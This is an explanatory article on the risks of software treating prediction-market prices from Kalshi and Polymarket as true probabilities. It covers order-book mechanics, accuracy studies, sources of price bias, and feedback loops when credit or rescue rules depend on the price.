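# Risks of Automated Systems Treating Market-Implied Probabilities as Ground Truth

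## What a market-implied probability is and how automated systems use it

A market-implied probability is the chance of an event inferred from a market price. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 62 cents implies a 62% chance of the event. Such contracts, called event contracts, trade on prediction markets and cover subjects including elections, interest rates, football matches and the weather. The two largest prediction markets in the United States are Kalshi and Polymarket.

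Since late 2025, technology and financial companies have been feeding these prices into search pages, a chatbot and risk software. A program that receives a price this way can treat it as ground truth, meaning it accepts the price as correct without further checks. The potential harm depends on how the price was formed and what the program does with it.

### From purchase to settlement

An event contract is a derivative, a financial contract whose value depends on some other variable. On June 10, 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, proposed changing which event contracts exchanges may list. The Congressional Research Service then described the American rules in *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

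Two traders who disagree about an event together put up the dollar that the winner will receive. In an example from Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?*, one pays 60 cents for Yes and the other pays 40 cents for No. Similarly, Polymarket matches an order for Yes at $0.60 with an order for No at $0.40 and converts the dollar into one Yes token and one No token. While trading is open, either trader can sell to someone else at the current price instead of waiting for the event.

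The exchange then settles the market by declaring the outcome and paying the holders. Each Kalshi contract specifies its source in advance, such as a statistics agency, a sports league or a particular weather station. After the market closes, staff check the source against the contract's rules, which takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. The winning side receives $1 per contract. On Polymarket, a proposer submits the outcome and posts a bond, and others have two hours to challenge it. A dispute can extend the wait to between four and six days.

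Trading sometimes continues after the event, while Kalshi waits for official confirmation. The price is therefore a forecast of what the named source will report under the contract's rules. That usually matches the event in the headline, but software that reads only the headline cannot detect when the two differ.

The price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens resembles a probability because traders compare it with their own estimates of the event's chance. A trader who puts that chance at *q* expects an average payout of *q* dollars, and so expects to gain *q* minus the price by buying. Traders whose *q* is above the price buy and those whose *q* is below it sell, until the price settles at a compromise among their estimates, weighted by the money each is willing to risk. Fees and the interest lost on tied-up cash distort the price a little, and hedging can distort it more. For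 example, a shipping company that would lose heavily if a port closed might pay 65 cents for a contract on the closure that it thinks is worth 60, because the contract works as insurance. Anyone who reads the price as a pure forecast will mistake the five-cent premium for a higher chance of closure.

Nobody seems to know how much of today's trading is of that sort. Institutional trading on Kalshi grew by 4,124% in six months, according to *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026). Brokers were arranging real hedges, but an economist thought that most of the growth came from parlays, which are combined bets that pay only if every part comes true.

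### One market, several probabilities

A market has more than one price at any moment, so quoting "the" market price means choosing one. Kalshi and Polymarket both run an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The highest price anyone offers to pay is the best bid, the lowest price anyone will accept is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. The same list covers both Yes and No, because a bid for Yes is also an ask for No at $1 minus that price. In Kalshi's help page *The Orderbook*, Yes has a bid of $0.71 and an ask of $0.74, so No has an ask of $0.29 and a bid of $0.26.

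Here is a small made-up order book for a contract that pays $1 if a port closes before March 1. The last trade was an hour ago, at $0.52.

| Standing orders for Yes | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | $0.80 | 500 |
| Offer to sell | $0.70 | 400 |
| Offer to sell (best ask) | $0.64 | 100 |
| Offer to buy (best bid) | $0.56 | 200 |
| Offer to buy | $0.50 | 300 |
| Offer to buy | $0.40 | 500 |

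A program can get four different probabilities from this market at the same moment, depending on which price it uses. The last trade gives 52%. The midpoint, the average of the best bid and the best ask, gives 60%. A buyer who wants 1,000 contracts has to accept increasingly high asks and pays $64 + $280 + $400 = $744, or 74.4 cents each, which implies about 74%. A seller of 1,000 has to accept increasingly low bids and receives $462, or 46.2 cents each, which implies about 46%.

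Polymarket displays the midpoint as the probability unless the spread is wider than $0.10, in which case it displays the last trade price. In the port example, the spread is eight cents, so the page shows 60%. If the trader offering 100 contracts at $0.64 cancels, the best ask becomes $0.70, the spread widens to 14 cents, and the page switches to the last trade price of 52%. The displayed chance of closure drops by eight points without a trade or any news, even though the midpoint rises to 63%.

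Developers face the same choice in code, because Polymarket's technical documentation, *Prices and Order Books*, describes separate requests for the best price on each side, the midpoint, the spread and the last trade. If a token has never traded and its order book is empty, the web API returns a placeholder last-trade price of "0.5" and leaves the trade-direction field empty. Polymarket's own software libraries return an explicit "nothing" instead. A program that calls the web API directly and reads only the price will therefore record a 50% probability for a token that has never traded. The order book also lists its best prices last. In the documentation's sample book, the first entries are a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 99 cents, so code that treats the first entries as the best prices would compute a midpoint of 50 cents for a contract whose midpoint is given elsewhere on the page as 8.5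 cents.

Some markets, mostly older ones on blockchains according to the explainer site Prediction Markets World, have no order book. They use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it by formula as people trade. The best-known formula is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If the program has sold *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, its price for Yes is

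e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where *b* is a constant that the operator picks. With *b* = 100, moving the price from 50% to 60% takes about 41 contracts and $22. With *b* = 10,000 it takes about $2,230. The operator pays for that sturdiness, since the most the program can lose on a Yes-or-No question is *b* times the natural logarithm of 2: $69 for the flimsy market and about $6,900 for the sturdy one. An automated market maker therefore never lacks a quote, but a quote is no sign that anyone has lately put thought or money behind it.

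In a thin market, a small trade moves the price a lot. A thin order book has few standing orders, while a thick one has many close to the current price. The same site can host both kinds of market. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach measured quoted spreads across 600 Polymarket markets and found them widest, at 13% to 18%, for the least likely events. Dubach attributes this to few traders being willing to post standing orders there. This is awkward for risk managers, who most want probabilities for unlikely disasters.

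### Four things software does with a price

The simplest thing an automated system can do with a market price is show it to someone. In November 2025, Google announced that users could ask a question, such as what GDP growth would be, and see current and past probabilities from Kalshi and Polymarket (Dunnette, *Google Finance adds AI features for research, earnings and more*). In July 2026, OpenAI began showing Kalshi's odds in ChatGPT for some searches about World Cup matches. OpenAI's help page describes the figures as "for informational purposes only" and says users cannot bet through the chatbot. The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* described the odds as real-time, but in *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results*, DeFi Rate's testers reported differences of about one percentage point from Kalshi's own site and suspected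 a delay.

Neither company describes anything that acts on the number. A displayed price does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so that person is also the safeguard. A football fan who sees France at 59% to reach the final can compare bookmakers' odds, but someone asking about GDP has less to check the number against. Google's price history would show a sudden jump. In ChatGPT, the label "Source: Kalshi" was not clickable when DeFi Rate tried it, so a user could not easily check the order book. Many people use prices as information, and Fortune (2026) reported that about 75% of Kalshi's visitors do not trade. *Tradeweb Enters Prediction Markets with Kalshi Page* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tradeweb, an electronic trading platform, has offered its American clients a page of live Kalshi probabilities since June 2026.

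A price can also be an input to a calculation. On August 5, 2026, TS Imagine, which sells risk software to financial institutions, added prediction-market probabilities to its platform. They feed stress tests and value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small share of days. The analysis updates automatically when the probability changes. In a simple example, a portfolio would lose $10 million if the port closed. Its expected loss is $5.2 million using the last trade, $6 million using the midpoint and $7.4 million using the price of a large order. We don't know which figure TS Imagine's clients would see, because the company did not disclose which markets supply the data, how it treats thin ones or how it turns a probability into a shock to a portfolio, as Chmiel noted in *TS Imagine Adds Prediction Market Probabilities to Institutional Risk Platform*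 (2026). TS Imagine's marketing material describes a layer that would reconcile definitions across markets and give compliance and risk teams a view they can audit, but it includes little about the checks now running.

Risk analysts can catch a bad input by asking why a loss estimate jumped overnight, provided they can trace the estimate to a contract and see how deep the market was. In July 2026 A-Team Insight reported that Kalshi did not yet sell full order-book depth and supplied historical data only ad hoc, so investors could not test a signal properly before relying on it. Kalshi has since launched a real-time depth feed, and in September the data company BMLL added Kalshi's historical order book to its service for hedge funds, according to The TRADE's *BMLL to integrate Kalshi's prediction market data into institutional coverage*. Analysts can now check a market's depth, but BMLL's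 product page, *Trades*, leaves out that step. It states that "the price of a binary contract is the implied probability of the outcome" and presents every trade as a direct observation of what real capital believed, although the two sides of a trade may well have believed different things.

An input can be even harder to see in text than in a spreadsheet. In April 2026, Kalshi agreed to supply live data to ProCap Financial, whose AI agents debate the figures and write research for paying subscribers, according to Blockport's *ProCap, Kalshi Launch AI Research on Prediction Markets*. A subscriber who reads the conclusion may never see which price it is based on.

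With an automatic trigger, the price itself sets off an action. Public examples that use prediction-market prices are scarce. TS Imagine launched a product for rule-based trading in April 2026, but The TRADE's *TS Imagine incorporates prediction markets data into platform* does not suggest that event probabilities trigger its rules. The closest case is a settlement rule at the brokerage Robinhood. According to its help page, *Event contract settlement*, if a tennis player withdraws before a match, the payout may be the last traded price before the announcement. The market's estimate then determines the payout, with no match result to correct it. In the port market, buying a single contract at $0.64 would raise the last traded price from $0.52.

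Kalshi takes more care with contracts on cryptocurrency prices. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, it bases the settlement figure on one observation per second over a minute, excluding the highest and lowest 20%. This removes the effect of a one-second spike. That kind of protection has to be part of the rule because an automated trigger leaves no time for a person to object. Blockchain lenders, which sell a borrower's collateral when a price oracle (a service that delivers outside prices to a program) reports a low enough figure, have learned this by losing money.

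Finally, a price can be a training label, the target value that a model is rewarded for matching. A price is available immediately and expresses a degree of probability, while an outcome may take months to arrive and is only a yes or a no. A few research groups have tried this with language models. The closest dated commercial example is again BMLL's September 2026 data, which hedge funds can use to calibrate their models, although it is unclear from the announcement whether prices would serve as inputs or targets.

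A model trained to minimize squared error against market prices learns the average price of an event, whereas one trained the same way on outcomes learns how often the event happens. If events of some type trade at 8 cents and happen 5% of the time, the price-trained model tends toward 8% and the outcome-trained model toward 5%. Testing the price-trained model on new prices will not reveal this error, because those prices contain it too, so the developer has to score the model against outcomes. Brief price distortions may also be impossible to reconstruct later, because Polymarket guarantees one-minute price history for only seven days and its permanent price history has intervals of three or twelve hours.

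### Feedback, manipulation and Goodhart's law

So far the price has been wrong by accident. Two further risks arise because someone, or something, is acting on it.

One risk is a feedback loop, also called reflexivity: the price changes a decision, the decision changes the outcome, and the outcome changes the price. For example, lenders' software might cut off a company's credit once the market-implied probability of its bankruptcy passes 30%. Losing credit makes bankruptcy more likely, so traders bid the price up, and more lenders' software cuts off credit. If the company fails, the high price will look like a good forecast, even if the company would have survived had it kept its credit. The loop can also make the predicted outcome less likely. A high price on flood damage might prompt a city to raise its barriers. If the barriers prevent the damage, a useful warning will be recorded as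 a wrong forecast. In both cases, comparing prices with outcomes gives a misleading picture of how useful the price was to the people who relied on it.

The other is manipulation. Price manipulation means trading to move a price rather than because the trader thinks it is wrong. Suppose a program acts when the port contract trades at 80 cents. Buying 501 contracts from the made-up book would take all the cheaper offers and reach that price, for a total of $344.80. The buyer still owns the contracts, and if the true chance of closure is 60%, they are worth $300.60 on average, so the manipulation costs about $44. The spread would then be 24 cents, so under Polymarket's display rule the site would show the last trade, 80%. Other traders have reason to sell at the inflated price and bring it back down, but the program may have acted by then. Settlement manipulation means changing the outside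 number that determines the contract's payout, for instance by warming the thermometer at the weather station named in a temperature contract.

Goodhart's law covers both risks. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, when central banks were trying to use the money supply to guide policy, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people tie decisions to it. If nobody acts on a market price, outsiders have little reason to spend even $44 to move it. If the price triggers a large automatic payment, that reason grows with the payment, while the order book may be no deeper than before.

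## How accurate market prices have been

Market prices have a good record in the subjects that researchers have studied most. One reason to trust them is that traders who are often wrong lose money and have less to trade with next time. Traders can also read public polls, surveys and models before they trade, so a busy market should rarely do much worse than the best public forecast.

### Calibration and the Brier score

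Researchers cannot judge a 70% forecast from one event, because the event either happens or it doesn't. They therefore look at many forecasts together and measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In a well-calibrated market, about 70% of the contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Suppose the home team wins five of ten football matches. A forecaster who gives the home team a 50% chance every time is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which matches the home team is more likely to win. A second forecaster gives the home team 80% in five matches, of which it wins four, and 20% in the other five, of which it wins one. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but is much more useful because the forecasts separate likely wins from likely losses.

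The Brier score captures the difference by averaging the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 50% forecaster scores 0.5² = 0.25. The better-informed forecaster misses by 0.2 in eight matches and by 0.8 in two, and scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. An overconfident forecaster who rounds those forecasts to 100% and 0% gets two matches completely wrong and scores 0.20.

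A low score can also come from easy questions. If a type of event happens only 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual cases. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) calculated this kind of baseline for a sample of settled Polymarket questions. Using the overall share of Yes outcomes as the probability for every recent question scored 0.216. A Brier score therefore means little without a baseline or another forecaster's score on the same questions to compare it with.

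### Elections, inflation and basketball

The longest record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which faculty at the University of Iowa have run since 1988. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared Iowa prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They checked whether each poll or the market's closing price on the poll's last day of interviewing was closer to the final vote split between the two main parties. The market was closer in 709 cases (74%). Its average error was 1.82 percentage points, against 3.37 for the polls.

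The market did as well more than 100 days before the election, when it was closer to the result than the polls in 268 of 360 comparisons, again 74%. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) gives the long-range result as 451 of 596, but that is the total for the first four elections at all distances from election day. One reason the market did better than the polls early on is that polls jump during a party's convention and then fall back, while Iowa prices barely reacted. The traders were betting on the November result, whereas pollsters ask how people would vote today.

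The Iowa markets were this accurate with very little money. Each account was capped at $500, and the total traded in these markets ranged from $3,628 in 1996 to $46,237 in 2004. They were also accurate even though their traders weren't a representative group, but mostly young, white, well-educated men.

The polls were a fairly weak benchmark, though. Berg and colleagues used raw polls because those are what the public sees, and did not correct for known patterns such as the jump after a party convention. When they averaged the five latest polls instead, the market was still closer 71% of the time overall, but the poll average was closer in 57 of 97 comparisons in the last month of the 2004 campaign. The 964 polls are also much weaker evidence than 964 independent polls would be, because they cover only five elections. A market that happens to be close to the result one year will beat dozens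 of polls that share the same error.

These Iowa contracts paid out according to a candidate's share of the vote, so a price of 52 cents was a forecast of 52% of the vote. Iowa also ran separate winner-takes-all contracts, whose prices do correspond to the chance of winning, as Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2003) explain in *Accuracy and Forecast Standard Error of Prediction Markets*. If forecasts of the vote share typically miss by about two points, a candidate expected to get 52% in a two-way race has roughly an 84% chance of winning. A program that reads the 52 cents as a 52% chance of winning will be too low by about 32 percentage points, even if the market's forecasts are accurate.

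The best evidence on contracts closer to those that financial software now takes in comes from *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), by Diercks, Katz and Wright, a Federal Reserve Board economist and two academics. They tested Kalshi's contracts on inflation, unemployment and interest rates from 2022 onward. Kalshi lists a series of contracts on each figure, such as whether inflation will exceed 2.5%, 2.6% and so on, and the differences between neighboring prices give a probability for each range. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on the day of the announcement. The benchmark is Bloomberg's survey of economists for the first three rows and federal funds futures, an older market in interest-rate bets, for the last.

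| Figure | Benchmark | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi was never significantly worse than the benchmark. Its lead on headline inflation was significant only at the 10% level, and its perfect score on interest rates beat futures only because of one meeting, in September 2024, when traders correctly favored a half-point cut over a quarter-point one. Kalshi's more practical advantage is that its prices move all day and cover the whole range of outcomes, while the survey gives a single number shortly before the release.

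Diercks and colleagues also tested calibration. If the prices are well calibrated, the actual figure should fall in the bottom 10% of the market-implied distribution 10% of the time, and in the bottom 50% half the time. Prices for core inflation and interest rates passed this test. Those for headline inflation and unemployment were borderline, because low readings occurred slightly more often than the prices implied. *Wisdom of Crowds* (2026) reports that Gürkaynak and Wolfers found an earlier, short-lived market in economic derivatives to be well calibrated too, and modestly better than surveys.

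Sports supply far more events. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, averaged the prices of Polymarket trades made before 1,136 basketball games and markets of the 2026 NBA season, giving larger trades more weight. The prices scored 0.2034, and a statistical correction trained on earlier seasons barely improved them. The score fell from 0.2047 a day before the game to 0.1999 an hour before. A trading model the researchers built to exploit any remaining errors lost money in 2026. These prices were about as accurate as one could reasonably expect from a busy market on a frequently repeated event.

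### The 2024 presidential election

Prediction markets owe much of their current reputation to the 2024 US presidential election. Beforehand, most poll-based forecasters described a very close race, while Polymarket had Donald Trump ahead by 58% to 42%, according to Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling* (2026). Trump won. Polymarket's squared error was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster at 50%, but we can't tell from one result whether the right probability was 50%, 58% or 90%.

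In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. Prices favored the right outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, an older and smaller exchange, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. A later version of the paper specifies that the PredictIt figure is for the eve of the election. Polymarket was the most visible of the three, and Nechepurenko concludes that a market's public authority had diverged from its accuracy.

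These percentages offer limited support for that conclusion. They appear to be hit rates, which measure how often the favored outcome happened, regardless of how strongly the market favored it. If every contract on an exchange trades at 67 cents and 67% of them pay out, the exchange has a hit rate of 67% and perfect calibration. An exchange that lists mostly near-certain outcomes will have a higher hit rate without being any better at forecasting. The platforms listed different contracts, which may partly explain their ranking.

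Clinton and Huang also found that identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, and that opportunities to profit from the gaps peaked in the final two weeks, when attention was greatest. If a candidate trades at 60% on one exchange and 55% on another, at least one of those prices is wrong as a probability. Software that reads only one exchange uses that exchange's price without detecting the disagreement.

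Polymarket does better on speed. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the same election and found that Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair accounted for nearly 85% of price discovery, a measure of where new information first moves prices. Polymarket may well have been both the quickest source on the presidential race and unreliable across its many smaller political markets. A program that relies on all of the site's prices because of its presidential market would not account for that difference.

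### Why an honest price can differ from the probability

Even if nobody is trying to manipulate a price, several ordinary costs can keep it away from the true probability.

Trading fees are the simplest reason a market price can differ from the probability traders assign to an event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance. With a fee of one cent per contract, the trader can't expect to profit at any price between 59 and 61 cents. That fee is small relative to 60 cents, but it is half the value of a two-cent contract. Kalshi's prices also cannot go below one cent, so a contract on an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance costs at least ten times what it is worth.

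Tying up money until settlement has a similar effect. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year and Yes trades at 4 cents. A trader can bet against it by buying No for 96 cents, which pays 99 cents on average, a return of about 3%. If a bank pays 4% and the exchange pays no interest on the deposit, the trader is better off with the bank. The price of Yes can therefore stay at 4 cents for months, even if everyone agrees that it should be 1 cent.

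Both costs distort prices in the same direction as the favorite-longshot bias, a pattern from horse racing in which horses at long odds win less often than their prices imply and favorites win more often. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, show how traders themselves can produce this bias. Betting against a long shot means putting up a lot of money to win a little, so the people who think it overpriced tend to run out of money first. In the same model, however, very cautious traders produce the opposite error, pricing long shots too low. A developer who subtracts a standard correction from every low price could therefore make some of those prices less accurate.

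This kind of error barely changes a Brier score. Pricing a 1% event at 4% raises the expected score by 0.03², or 0.0009, which would be too small to notice among the basketball results. In a risk model that multiplies the price by a $10 million loss, the same error raises the expected loss from $100,000 to $400,000.

The last gap is the risk premium, the extra that people pay for protection or demand for bearing risk. Suppose a recession has a 20% chance, and a dollar is worth one and a half times as much to traders in a recession as in good times, because that is when they are short of money. The price of a contract that pays $1 in a recession will then be about

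(0.20 × 1.5) / (0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.27.

The recession contract would cost 27 cents even if every trader knew that the chance of a recession was 20%. Economists call the 27% a risk-neutral probability. It is the right number for pricing insurance, but it overstates how often recessions happen.

Option prices, which banks have long used to infer the chances of market moves, contain this premium. In 2025, options on a short-term lending rate implied that no cut in interest rates was the most likely outcome for the autumn, while prices on Kalshi and in federal funds futures implied a higher chance of a cut. Diercks and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a technical difference between the rates, and suggest that large institutions were also buying protection against rates staying high. Kalshi's smaller traders have less to hedge, but its prices also somewhat overstated the odds of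 high inflation and high unemployment, which people would most want to insure against.

Credit prices work the same way. If a company's bonds yield three percentage points more than government bonds and lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, the simple calculation gives a default probability of 3 / 0.60 = 5% a year. If one of those three points is payment for bearing risk, the probability is 2 / 0.60 = 3.3%, but the bond's price alone isn't enough to determine that split.

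These gaps were probably small in the Iowa markets. Cash in an Iowa account earned no interest whether or not its owner traded, and Berg and colleagues argue that accounts capped at $500 were too small for serious hedging. The exchanges that now supply prices to risk software have much bigger customers.

### What a price reveals about traders' beliefs

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) found that the price in a simple market would reveal little about the crowd's average opinion, although people often describe market prices as that average.

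In Manski's model, traders care only about expected profit. Each has a fixed budget that is too small to move the price alone and is unrelated to the trader's beliefs. A trader therefore spends the whole budget on Yes if they think the event's probability is even slightly above the price, and on No if they think it is even slightly below.

Let π be the price of a Yes contract and *F* the share of the market's money spent on Yes contracts. For every dollar in the market, that share buys *F*/π Yes contracts and the rest buys (1 − *F*)/(1 − π) No contracts. Each Yes needs a matching No, so the two numbers must be equal, which happens only when *F* = π. At a price of 0.60, 60% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 60% and 40% to people who think it is below, but the price does not show how far above or below their estimates are.

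The average belief is lowest if the Yes buyers all think the chance is barely over 60% and the No buyers think it is almost zero, which gives 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.36. It is highest if the Yes buyers are almost certain and the No buyers think the chance is just under 60%, which gives 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84. A price of 60 cents is therefore compatible with any average belief between 36% and 84%. For a price of π dollars, the limits are π² and 2π − π².

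The range narrows toward the ends of the scale, and at 5 cents it runs from 0.25% to 9.75%. Manski calls such prices very informative, which is true in percentage points. They may be less informative for estimating the chance of a disaster, since the top of that range is 39 times the bottom. Letting traders learn from the price doesn't necessarily improve the price. If they move their estimates toward it but stay on the same side, they make the same trades and the price doesn't change.

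Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that real people seldom bet everything they have on a slight disagreement. They gave traders a standard form of caution, logarithmic utility, under which each extra dollar matters less the richer a person is. A trader with wealth *y* who puts the chance at *q* then buys

*y* × (*q* − π) / (π × (1 − π))

contracts, with a negative number meaning a bet on No. Small disagreements lead to small bets. If wealth is unrelated to belief, purchases and sales balance exactly when π equals the average of *q*, so the price is the average belief. If richer traders hold different views, the price is an average weighted by wealth.

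With other kinds of caution, the price no longer matches the average belief exactly, but it is usually close. When beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price generally stayed within about a point of the average. Doubling the spread widened the gap, though it remained small for ordinary levels of caution. The price was closest to the average between 20 and 80 cents and furthest from it near zero and one dollar.

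Wolfers and Zitzewitz also examined the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win. They searched for distributions of belief that would fit both facts. Under every combination of assumptions they tried, the average estimate of Bush's chance of winning was close to 55%.

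Wolfers and Zitzewitz's reply is persuasive for everyday use, because Manski's extreme cases require two camps with almost nobody in between and traders willing to stake their whole budgets. But beliefs about a bitter election or a war might split into camps, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that their result may fail in such cases. The final version of Manski's paper accepts the logarithmic case and concludes that in general the price depends jointly on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk, which a program given only the price cannot separate.

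A price could also be a good forecast without equaling the traders' average belief. The economics blog Marginal Revolution raised this objection to Manski in *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) and pointed out that he had offered no better way to combine people's information. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* later examined an alternative. Traders in a market on geopolitical events had to state their own probability before each trade. Combining those probabilities using a tested formula predicted events at least as well as the prices did. Using both was more accurate than using prices alone, so the prices had left out some of what the traders knew.

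### What accuracy records cannot show

Market prices can be accurate on average even when many individual prices are wrong, which matters because software acts on one price at a time. Suppose a hundred contracts trade at 60 cents, but half of the events really have a 40% chance and half have an 80% chance. About 60 will happen, so the prices will look perfectly calibrated. A program that acts whenever the price is above 50 cents will still act wrongly on the fifty events that have a 40% chance. Averaging also hides a price that was badly off for ten minutes, which is long enough to set off an automatic trigger.

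Good accuracy records also come mostly from busy markets. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared an order book with an automated market maker in an experiment with 147 questions and over 1,300 forecasters. The market maker was more accurate, most clearly on questions that had few traders or had just opened. An order book's record on popular questions is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it is in thin markets, and so is the record of an exchange that forms prices differently.

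Most of these prices had little effect on the events they predicted. A basketball team does not play worse because its contract fell to 40 cents, and the inflation figure for March does not depend on what Kalshi's traders expected. Berg and colleagues knew of no evidence that voters responded to the Iowa market's prices. These conditions are ideal for testing a forecast, but they don't hold when a lender's software cuts off a company's credit because a contract on its bankruptcy reached 30 cents. Losing credit can help cause the bankruptcy.

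Outsiders also had little to gain by distorting the prices. Traders in Iowa's vote-share market exchanged a total of $312 in the last week of the 1996 campaign, and no payment outside the market depended on the result. Berg and colleagues thought that political campaigns would struggle to profit from manipulating such a market, partly because nobody could predict how voters would react. In a footnote, they wrote that manipulation might be more viable if a market's price set a policy and the decision maker followed a known rule.

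## Models of what happens when decisions depend on the price

Economists and computer scientists have built models of markets whose prices affect the events they predict. In these models, a price is correct if it equals the chance of the event once everyone has reacted to that price. There is exactly one correct price if nobody reacts, but there may be two or none when a decision depends on the price.

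Two examples with invented companies show how this happens. In both, traders know all the probabilities, pay no fees and care only about expected profit, so prices include no risk premium.

### A credit rule and a rescue rule

The first company depends on a loan. It has a 20% chance of failing if it keeps the loan and a 70% chance if it loses it. The lender's software cancels the loan when a contract on the company's failure trades at 50 cents or more.

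If the contract trades at 20 cents, the software leaves the company's credit in place and the company has a 20% chance of failing, so the price is correct. If the contract trades at 70 cents, the software cuts the credit and the company has a 70% chance of failing, so that price is also correct. Trading moves any other price toward one of these two. At 45 cents, the software leaves the credit in place and the contract is worth only 20 cents, so traders sell. At 55 cents, the software cuts the credit and the contract is worth 70 cents, so they buy.

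The company is the same in both cases, so its health doesn't determine which price prevails. If the cut is permanent, a false rumor that lifts the price to 50 cents for just a minute makes 70 cents correct from then on. Anyone who would gain from the company's failure therefore has a reason to push the price up.

As in the earlier example of a lender's feedback loop, the high price would look like a good forecast. If contracts on the failure of a hundred such companies trade at 70 cents, about 70 of the companies will fail, but only about 20 would have failed if the lender had ignored the market.

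Two prices are correct because the software's threshold of 50% lies between 20% and 70%. With a threshold of 75%, a price of 70 cents would leave the credit in place, so the contract would be worth 20 cents, and that would be the only correct price. But to choose that threshold, the lender has to know how likely the company would be to fail without credit, and a market price of 20 cents doesn't contain that information.

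The second company has a possible rescuer, such as a government. The company fails 80% of the time without a rescue and 10% of the time with one. A program starts the rescue when the contract on failure trades at 50 cents or more.

In this case, no price is correct. Below 50 cents there is no rescue, so the contract is worth 80 cents. At 50 cents or above there is a rescue, so it is worth 10 cents. Traders who see a price of 49 cents should buy, but their buying pushes the price to 50 cents and triggers the rescue, which reduces the contract's value to 10 cents. In practice the price might stay near 50 cents while traders guess whether it will be below that level when the program checks. If they put the chance of a rescue at 43%, the contract is worth 50 cents. With a threshold of 30%, the same company's contract would stay near 30 cents, so anyone using the price to judge the company's health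 would mostly be measuring the program's threshold.

A graded rule restores a correct price. Suppose the probability of a rescue equals the market price *p*, so that a price of 30 cents brings a 30% chance of rescue. The price is then correct when

*p* = 0.80 × (1 − *p*) + 0.10 × *p* = 0.80 − 0.70*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.80 / 1.70, or about 47%. There is now a single answer because a small change in the price produces only a small change in the chance of failure.

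Under the graded rule, however, the company goes without a rescue 53% of the time and fails 47% of the time, whereas a rescuer who always stepped in would cut failures to 10%. The credit rule has a similar trade-off. If the lender withdrew credit gradually, so that each one-point rise in the price added half a point to the chance of failure, the correct price would solve *p* = 0.20 + 0.50*p*, which gives 40%. This price is unique and accurate, but the company is twice as likely to fail as it would be if the lender never looked at the market.

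For both graded rules, the correct price is *a* / (1 − *s*), where *a* is the chance of failure when the price is zero and *s* is the change in that chance, in points, for each one-point rise in the price. For the credit rule *s* is 0.5, and for the rescue rule it is −0.7. When nobody reacts to the price, *s* is zero and the correct price is *a*.

### Prices that anticipate the decision

The problem with the rescue rule came up in monetary policy long before today's prediction markets. In the 1990s, some economists proposed that central banks set policy using private forecasts of inflation, including those implied by asset prices. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied this idea in a model where prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both supply and demand. If the central bank strictly kept the forecast at its target, the model typically had no rational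 expectations equilibrium, that is, no state in which people's forecasts are right on average given the policy that those forecasts lead to.

For example, suppose the target is 2% and the bank always hits it. Everyone then forecasts 2%, whatever is happening to demand or energy costs, so the forecast no longer contains the information the bank needs to offset those shocks, and the bank can't keep hitting the target. In Bernanke and Woodford's model, looser rules based on forecasts were instead especially likely to allow more than one set of self-confirming forecasts, as the credit rule does.

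Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank needs its own explicit model of how policy affects the economy. According to Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, they would still let the bank feed private forecasts of shocks into that model. Distinguishing shocks from outcomes that policy affects is useful for software too. A forecast of inflation may stop being informative once a central bank acts on it, but a forecast of drought stays informative because interest rates don't affect the rain.

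Woolsey objected that the argument assumes all forecasters share one true model of the economy. If they did, the bank could hire one of them. In reality forecasters disagree and the bank may be wrong, so Woolsey wanted it to combine its own forecast with private ones. That is a good reason to keep looking at markets, but the difficulty remains because traders who disagree about the economy can still anticipate what the bank will do.

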